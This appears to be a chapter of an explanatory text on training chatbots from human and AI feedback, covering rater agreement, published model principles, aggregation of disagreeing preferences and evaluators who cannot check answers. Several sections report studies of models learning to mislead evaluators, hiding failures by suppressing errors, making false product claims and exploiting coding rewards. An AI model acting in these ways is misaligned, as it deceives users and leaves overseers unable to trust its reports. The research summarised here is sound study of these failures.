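InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random between two replies. OpenAI hired a second group without the screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have made raters more consistent, though it may have made them better at noticing sensitive content.

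An agreement rate of 73% could have two different causes. If each rater picks the better reply 84% of the time, two raters will agree in about 73% of cases (0.84<sup>2</sup> + 0.16<sup>2</sup>). But two raters chosen at random will also agree 73% of the time if nobody makes a mistake and 84% of people prefer one reply while 16% prefer the other. A developer should correct the minority's answers in the first case, but doing so in the second would mean overruling people about their own preferences.

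An earlier OpenAI project suggests that slips and misreadings matter. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have corrected mistakes or led people to defer to a persuasive colleague. Taking the most common answer from three raters also increased agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%.

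Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money, so the training data rarely showed whether a second rater would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues note that the average preference may also be the wrong target. For example, they suggest that raters from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text mainly affects that group.

### Hired raters and AI judges in 2025 and 2026

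Researchers still select raters in ways that narrow the range of opinion. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited native English speakers with degrees from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Fifty people took a qualifying test on ten pairs of replies that were easy to tell apart, and the researchers hired 16 who got at least nine right, at $16 an hour. Even so, these raters' agreement ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the type of task. A test this easy can exclude careless people, but it can't establish which reply a good rater should prefer in harder cases.

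Commercial developers buy much of their data from specialist vendors. Lambert says a typical contract is worth about $500,000 and covers several batches, and that much of the early work is thrown away while the buyer and vendor refine the instructions. Outsiders usually don't see those instructions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

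Developers can also produce some comparisons without hiring anyone. Lambert's example is to ask a model to describe the ocean in lowercase, then ask again without that condition. A program can check which reply is in lowercase and label it the winner. Many qualities are harder to check, so developers increasingly ask a language model to judge the replies.

In an early test of AI judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other on 81% (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). They also found that AI judges could favour longer replies, replies shown in a particular position and their own output. Agreement with people is also a limited test, since a judge that shares human biases will pass it.

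A rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, makes the judge's standards more explicit. For *HealthBench* (2025), an OpenAI test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a language model checked which criteria each reply met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubric scores as the reward for training models.

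The points a rubric gives each criterion matter as much as the criteria. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan with a serious flaw, and the rubric gives 5 points for naming the flaw and 3 for warmth. A blunt reply that names the flaw scores higher than a warm one that ignores it. If naming the flaw is worth 2 points, the warm reply scores higher. Written rubrics at least let colleagues debate these numbers before training, which they can't do with the unstated standards of 40 contractors.

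### What published principles say about users' interests

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI first released its document, the Model Spec, in 2024 and has revised it many times. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, and ranks the instructions the model may receive. A few "root" rules override everything else. Instructions from OpenAI's system messages rank next, then those from developers, then those from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI puts as much as it can at the lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

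The Model Spec treats users' long-term interests mostly as limits on what the model, or OpenAI itself, may do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that one section commits the company to optimizing replies for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Somebody still has to decide which time is beneficial, which can be hard, as with the viewer who enjoyed three hours of videos and regretted them the next morning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added another section in October 2025 to discourage emotional reliance on the assistant and behaviour that could isolate people. Users can't switch this section off because it's a root rule, but they can change the default of avoiding flattery.

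Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests, without being paternalistic, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If the student with the homework problem had said in the first week that they wanted to understand the subject, that would be a reason to give a hint.

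The OpenAI and Anthropic documents go well beyond the InstructGPT instructions, under which raters judged whether a reply helped with the task in front of them. Both also reject engagement for its own sake. They differ most in how much they leave to the model's judgement. OpenAI states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own, because models that chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of the good would put the company in charge of morality. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and use judgement, with firm rules for a small number of dangerous cases. Its approach is closer to the reflective account of user value, and more open to the objection that a system may be wrong about what someone would endorse.

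Developers' values also appear in the examples they choose. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts a reply that focuses on the need to justify the business ethically as a violation. A public health agency writing the same guidance might well have made the opposite choice. OpenAI reports that any employee can propose changes and that dozens have contributed text, which brings in more views than a single author would, but only those of the company's staff.

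### How written principles become a training signal

A developer can turn principles into training data by giving them as instructions to human raters or to a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the second approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. Their model wrote a reply to a harmful request, criticized it against a written principle and revised it, and they trained the model on the revised replies. They then showed a model two replies and a principle, asked which reply fitted the principle better, and trained a reward model on the answers. This replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but people still supplied those for helpfulness.

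Anthropic has since extended the method. Claude now uses the constitution to write conversations where the document might be relevant, produce replies that fit it, and rank possible replies. OpenAI uses a related technique called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering.

With either method, a phrase such as "long-term interests" affects training only through how a model interprets it in particular conversations. If the judging model treats long answers as more educational, they will score well on long-term interests, even though nobody wrote a rule favoring length. A developer can check for this by having people label a sample of the same conversations and looking at where their labels differ from the judge's.

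Publishing a principle doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic ChatGPT update in April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that reward favored sycophancy. The company says models can depart from the Spec because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches something contrary to it, or misses unusual situations.

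In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples of each. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved from model to model, although some of the improvement comes from holding older models to newer rules. Lambert objects that outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the published text but can't inspect the steps between them. To find out at which step a principle was lost, they would need the raters' instructions, the rubrics and a sample of the resulting labels.

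### Asking the public for principles

Some developers and researchers have asked the public what the principles should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the most complete attempt. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate and unusable statements, kept the remaining ones that had broad support across groups of like-minded voters, and rewrote them as principles for training.

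About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour to promote than bad behaviour to avoid. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test that covers nine characteristics, such as age and disability.

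The experiment shows that a developer can use principles drawn from the public without making a model less capable. It's less clear that the public chose the model's behaviour. Requiring support across groups excluded the most divisive statements, on which a developer most needs an answer, and the researchers decided how to merge and word the rest.

In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible replies to contentious prompts and explain their choices, rather than to suggest general rules. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, found that they largely agreed, and used some of the disagreements to revise the text. According to the September 2025 release notes, this process led to several changes to the sections on staying within limits and on seeking the truth. OpenAI decided which disagreements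 to act on, so the participants' role was only advisory.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect more than votes in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive prompts, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each person to find the value behind their answer, for example by asking what they would pay attention to in a good conversation about the choice. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a network with arrows pointing from each value to the values that participants considered wiser in a given situation.

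About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. That is impressive for such divisive subjects, but participants had just come out of a friendly interview, and the study didn't test whether they would endorse what a trained chatbot later says. The interviewing model may also have steered people towards values that sound agreeable in the abstract.

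### Combining raters who disagree

When people disagree, a developer needs a way to combine their judgments. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of value from a brief answer and nothing from a detailed one, while 40% gain 5 units from a detailed answer and nothing from a brief one. If everyone votes for the answer they gain more from, the brief answer wins 60 to 40. But giving everyone a brief answer produces an average value of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while giving everyone a detailed one produces 0.4 × 5 = 2.0.

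A reward model trained on these votes will favour brevity because the votes don't record how much each person gains. It also can't learn to treat the two groups differently unless the prompt reveals which group the user belongs to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that when raters compare every pair of replies equally often, standard training ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other replies.

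This follows from how training fits the Bradley–Terry formula. At the best fit, each reply's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as their win totals.

Rankings by Borda count can depend on which other replies the developer includes. Suppose raters also see a padded answer, which adds filler to the detailed one. Everyone prefers the detailed answer to the padded one, but the 40% who want detail prefer even the padded answer to the brief one.

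| Reply | Wins against brief | Wins against detailed | Wins against padded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The detailed answer now ranks first, even though 60% of people still prefer the brief answer to it and nobody's preferences have changed. A developer could cause this reversal without noticing by sampling from a model whose replies tend to ramble.

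Real raters are also inconsistent, which can help the minority. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, those who gain 1 from brevity will choose brevity 73% of the time, and those who gain 5 from detail will choose detail 99% of the time. Detail then wins by 56% to 44%. The vote partly reflects how strong people's preferences are because they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But this effect soon levels off. If the minority gained 50 from detail instead of 5, the average benefit of detailed answers would rise tenfold, and the vote would change by less than one percentage point.

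Developers have several alternatives to pooling everyone's votes. Suppose the chatbot can also give a layered answer (a short summary with details underneath) worth 0.5 to the majority and 4 to the minority. The chosen reply then depends on the method.

| Method | Reply chosen | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the pairwise votes | Brief | 0.6 |
| Maximize average benefit | Detailed | 2.0 |
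| Maximize the benefit to the worse-off group | Layered | 1.9 |
| Personalize perfectly | Brief for 60%, detailed for 40% | 2.6 |

Pooling comparisons is simple and weights each one equally, but it ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Maximizing average benefit corrects this only if a developer can measure benefits on a common scale. Otherwise, a person who calls every preference extremely strong would count for more than someone who answers modestly.

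Personalization gives the best result in the table because each group gets what it wants, but the chatbot has to work out who is in which group. If a wrong guess is worth nothing to the user, the chatbot must guess correctly more than 77% of the time to do better than giving everyone a detailed answer (2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77). Personalizing length is also less risky than personalizing answers about politics or health, where the preferred answer could confirm a false belief or harm someone else. Ouyang and colleagues suggested letting different groups use models that reflect their own values, but warned that those models could still affect the rest of society.

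Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences into a decision, offers many other rules. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose among them deliberately instead of adopting one by accident. One such rule, which favours the worse-off group, finds a good compromise here but ignores the size of the groups. If only 1% of users wanted detail, it would still pick the layered answer and halve the benefit to the other 99%. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Lambert cites, shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable fairness conditions, so a developer has to decide which condition to give up.

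Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest change. They train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. If the range is wide, raters probably disagree for reasons the data don't include. In the example, the detailed answer would have a wide range, so the developer could ask users which kind of answer they want.

### Length, style and confidence

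Raters reward some qualities that have little to do with the developer's instructions. Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward based only on reply length and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had achieved in their tests. If a reward that ignores content does nearly as well, high ratings are weak evidence that training improved the content, although longer replies are sometimes better because they can cover more.

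AI judges also tend to favor longer replies. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examines AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares other models' replies. One model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be more concise or more verbose. A statistical correction for length narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6% and made the test's rankings match human votes more closely.

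Those human votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. In 2024, its operators estimated how much style had affected the votes. They found that length mattered most, with smaller effects from formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. Some models moved several places in the ranking once the operators adjusted for style. Visitors may like neat formatting in a quick comparison but still find it tiresome in daily use.

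A confident tone also influences raters. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write replies that varied in assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive replies than the researchers did. The study also found some evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Instructions to raters can push models too far the other way, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging shows.

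Reward models can exaggerate these tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on replies altered to be longer, more heavily formatted, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The models favored the altered version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with human judges in about 40% of cases. Further training on examples that marked the altered reply as worse reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

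Such corrections require the developer to decide how much of a preference is bias. A length penalty will remove padding, but it will also lower the scores of the long answers that the 40% in the example value most. A developer could better estimate how much of the preference is for length itself by asking raters to choose between answers that contain the same information but differ in length.

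## Feedback from people who cannot check the answer

A rater who wants a correct answer can still approve a wrong one because the error is hard to see. A rater who prefers a padded answer because it is long instead values the wrong thing, and arguably so does a user who recognizes flattery and enjoys it. Pointing out the flaw is one way to tell these failures apart, because a rater who missed an error will usually withdraw their approval, while a user who likes flattery may not mind.

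The remedies also differ, because developers can tell raters to ignore length, but telling them to reward correctness helps little if they are already trying to. Reviewers of official decisions have the same difficulty when the file contains nothing that would reveal a mistake.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers so they could check people's verdicts. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The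 researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts.

One version of the reading model was trained with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and the other with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests.

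| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates before and after are measured on the same questions.

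After RLHF, the models' errors were harder to catch, even though evaluators put in at least as much effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and after it they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, invented evidence became more believable, and arguments for wrong answers stopped contradicting themselves. Programs became harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs could pass. One program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written for the same problem before RLHF was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's tests.

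### A dispute about the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. In the reading task, the training software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true.

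Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model with room for the whole passage. They also gave the passage to the reward model and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original setup, did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human evaluations or the other two training runs. They think similar cuts may have affected the programming results, but would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of that effect.

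*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said they had withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate people too busy to check a long source. But busy people can usually check something, as the evaluators did in three minutes. Giving the reward model no passage at all is a much more extreme restriction.

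The critique casts little doubt on the human results. People who had the passage still approved about 70% of the wrong answers from a model trained to sound plausible. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when a training signal doesn't reflect whether answers are correct, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

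### Hiding failures and over-reporting effort

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this incentive. Their evaluator knows what they want but sees only part of what a system did, such as a log file. The evaluator forms beliefs about the rest and scores the system by the value they expect. Training on these scores maximizes how good the system's work looks on average, which may differ from how good it is. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the difference the evaluation error:

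evaluation error = average value as it appears to the evaluator − true average value

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands, can try to install some software. Not trying is worth 0 to the user, success is worth 10, and failure is worth −5. Half of all attempts succeed. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages. The user would dislike this, so a hidden failure is worth −6. A hidden failure leaves the same log as not trying. An evaluator who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, and so expects a value of 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

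| Strategy | True average value | Average value as it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training will favour hiding errors, although this is worse for the user than showing them. Mild suspicion does not prevent this, because a hidden failure looks better than a visible one unless the evaluator thinks there is more than a 5/6 chance (about 83%) that a failure is hidden behind an empty log. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better because the evaluator overestimates its work more.

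Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose another installation leaves no message when it succeeds, unless the agent adds a long report that the user would rather not read. Success is worth 5 without the report and 3 with it, and failure is worth −1. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, and errors are always visible. An evaluator who sees no message thinks there is only a 20% chance that the agent installed the software, and so expects a value of 0.2 × 5 = 1.

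| Strategy | True average value | Average value as it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Try, without a report | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Try, with a long report | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Don't try | 0 | 1.0 |

Training will now favour the long report. This is overjustification, in which a system gives up some true value so that the evaluator underestimates it less. A more trusting evaluator would not necessarily fix this. If the evaluator thought an empty log was more than 44% likely to mean success, not trying would look best, and the agent would get credit for work it never did.

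Lang and colleagues prove that if no behaviour both looks best and is best, a system that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator believes. In four small simulations based on these examples, ordinary training never found the best strategy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three of them. But developers would have to know those beliefs, which vary from person to person. Some information is also missing from the feedback. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent was ready to suppress errors, so comparing logs can't reveal how much the user minds suppressed errors.

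### Ratings before and after the consequences

People often find out later whether advice was good. A man who believes in a herbal supplement might rate a chatbot's reassurance highly today and poorly after his next blood pressure reading. An immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen, so a chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed collecting ratings after the evaluator has seen the consequences. Waiting for real consequences can be slow or harmful, so they used a language model to simulate them. In their main task, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the product details. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer had learned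 about the purchase. Language models played the customers during training.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. They scored a purchase as −1 if it lacked the required feature. Buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
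|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between these chatbots, though one left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that RLHF increased the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to over 80%. In the shopping task, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

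Hindsight can reduce the incentive to mislead even when the simulation is inaccurate. If the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, the chatbot can't improve that outcome by exaggerating. An inaccurate simulation could still teach it to recommend the wrong things.

The method suits advice that leads to a decision with a clear result, such as a purchase. Liang and colleagues also tested it in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice. It is harder to apply when the consequences take years, have many causes or never come to light. Someone who stops worrying about their blood pressure because of a chatbot's advice may have a stroke ten years later and never connect the two. The human study avoided these difficulties because the researchers knew the truth about every product and told buyers straight away.

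### AI help for evaluators

Another response is to give the rater an assistant, a second model that writes a critique of the answer for the rater to consider before deciding. The rater could then check the line the critique points to instead of searching 200 lines of code for a bug. But automation bias is a danger here too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters may always defer to an assistant that gives them a verdict with a persuasive explanation.

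*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking facts. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than raters with no help. Showing raters only search results, or a debate, neither misled them when the assistant was wrong nor helped them when it was right, possibly because they ignored what they were shown. No form of help made raters fully accurate, even when the assistant was right.

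Whether an assistant's advice helps raters overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose raters judge 70% of answers correctly alone, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. The advice improves their average accuracy only if it is right more than 57% of the time. In training, even an improvement in average accuracy may not be enough, because a chatbot can still get high scores for answers with errors that the assistant misses.

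*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI systems reviewed papers for the AAAI-26 conference. In written comments, some respondents praised the AI reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, while others complained that the AI had misread papers. The comments show that both happened, but not how often.

An assistant may also miss the same errors as the model it is checking. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential condition from a database command. They asked two language models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user comment that explained the fix. They also ran the test on real conversations in which users had complained about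 a reply or corrected it.

| Share of errors or complaints resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Unsurprisingly, models do better when someone explains the fix. In a smaller test, just saying that something was wrong also raised the larger model's rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and the smaller model's from 49.2% to 59.5%.

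The researchers then asked a stronger AI judge to compare the larger model's two versions in cases where that model had fixed the problem only with feedback. The judge preferred the corrected version in only 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. In a related test, the larger model itself chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix alone, but only 72.2% of the time for errors it couldn't fix without help. An AI critic may therefore be least useful for the errors that raters most need help with.

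The paper's title overstates this result, since the larger model fixed most planted errors without feedback. The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. The researchers used another AI judge to decide whether a revision had resolved a complaint, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on planted errors.

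AI critique works best for errors that a person can confirm once they are pointed out, such as a misquoted passage or a faulty line of code. It helps much less when the critic makes the same mistake as the chatbot, or when confirming an error takes as much expertise as finding it. A user who has run the code or followed the instructions may have information that neither the chatbot nor the critic has.

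### Rewards from checkable outcomes

Wen and colleagues used a program to reward correct answers, which improved accuracy and made the models' wrong answers mislead people far less often. Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests something similar, since a reward model given the passage had some basis for scoring true answers higher.

A check that covers too little recreates the original problem. The two easy tests that misled the students were also an automatic reward, whereas the full set averaged 34 tests per problem. More tests would help, but a model might still pass them without doing the task. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a study in which a model learned to exploit the rewards in coding exercises that Anthropic used for real training. The researchers had first taught the model about such exploits, so the study doesn't show how often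 models would find them on their own.

Automatic checking works for mathematics with known answers, proofs that software can verify and code with thorough tests, but not for most advice, explanation or writing. Even in coding, tests don't show that a program is easy to maintain or does what the user needed. Rewarding a model only for its final answer also doesn't train it to explain that answer honestly.

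### Verdicts from users who saw the result

Users can check some things that no program can, so a system could learn only from their verdicts on those things. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how a small language model performs when it learns from its own work. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks for simulated users. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. In some runs the judge knew the true outcome, and in others it was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction.

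In a simulated shop, users knew whether the purchase was right, but they were often polite about failures. One version of the model that read their reactions classified remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as approval. Three of the five runs with that version trained on one to three of these misclassified failures on the first night and never recovered.

Kongsilp then built a version that first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by learning from true outcomes. But users rarely gave clear approval, so the model got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 from true outcomes. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

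In a customer service test, better reading of reactions could not solve the problem, because customers saw the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had changed a booking or an order correctly. They sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done, and 80% of the lessons the model learned from their reactions were failures. The table shows the share of test tasks that the larger of two small models completed before and after 30 days, averaged over three runs.

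| Source of lessons | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Customers' reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The difference is clearest in the airline tasks. Before any training, airline customers seemed satisfied after 30% of failed tasks but only 6% of successful ones. One likely reason is that the correct response in some of these tasks was to refuse the customer's request. Learning from true outcomes also had a drawback, as performance in telecom fell sharply. About three-quarters of the lessons from true outcomes came from airline tasks.

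Kongsilp concludes that a system should trust a verdict only when the user could check the result, and should learn nothing from unclear reactions. The evidence comes from very small models, simulated users and only a few runs of each kind, so the effects may differ in size in commercial chatbots. The reasoning applies more generally, because a user's reaction can't contain information the user never had.

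The rule lets a system learn from someone who has run a program, opened a delivery or cooked from a recipe. It excludes feedback on many legal, medical and technical questions, which people often ask because they can't judge the answer. Some of this feedback may become usable later. Kongsilp suggests learning from what users eventually do, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. The system would then give a customer's immediate thanks for a changed flight much less weight than a complaint the customer later made from the airport.

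## Training chatbots on their users' reactions

A chatbot's users know why they asked a question and often find out whether the answer helped, while hired raters have to guess both. Han and colleagues at Meta, who object that raters may not share users' priorities, want developers to train chatbots on real users' reactions. They claim only that these reactions are a practical proxy for satisfaction.

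Training on users' reactions also gives the company's staff less say in what counts as a good answer, which should appeal to anyone worried about paternalism. But the company still chooses which reactions to count. Most users never react, and those who do often react before acting on the answer. Meta and OpenAI have both tried this kind of training in products with very large audiences.

### Hearts at Meta

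Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. Han and colleagues considered hearts as a training signal, along with others such as thumbs-up, the tone of the user's next message and whether the user came back the next day. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last point, they examined how each reaction correlated with retention, which they defined as using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after first trying it. Hearts had the strongest positive correlation, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as how many prompts a user wrote on the first day.

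That analysis compares users, but training depends on comparing replies. Enthusiastic people may both leave more hearts and keep using the product. If so, a reply that earns an extra heart may not make anyone more likely to return.

Hearts are also rare. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get them. They treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, although many users who left none were presumably content.

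The reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests. But nobody had optimized those versions for hearts, and a proxy is usually most reliable before anyone optimizes for it. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom leave hearts on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct this.

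They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models trained on paid raters' judgements. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
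|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts.

The most obvious side effect was more frequent goodbyes. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye almost every time. Per million replies, this version produced about 280 more hearts than the baseline and about 21,000 more replies containing "bye".

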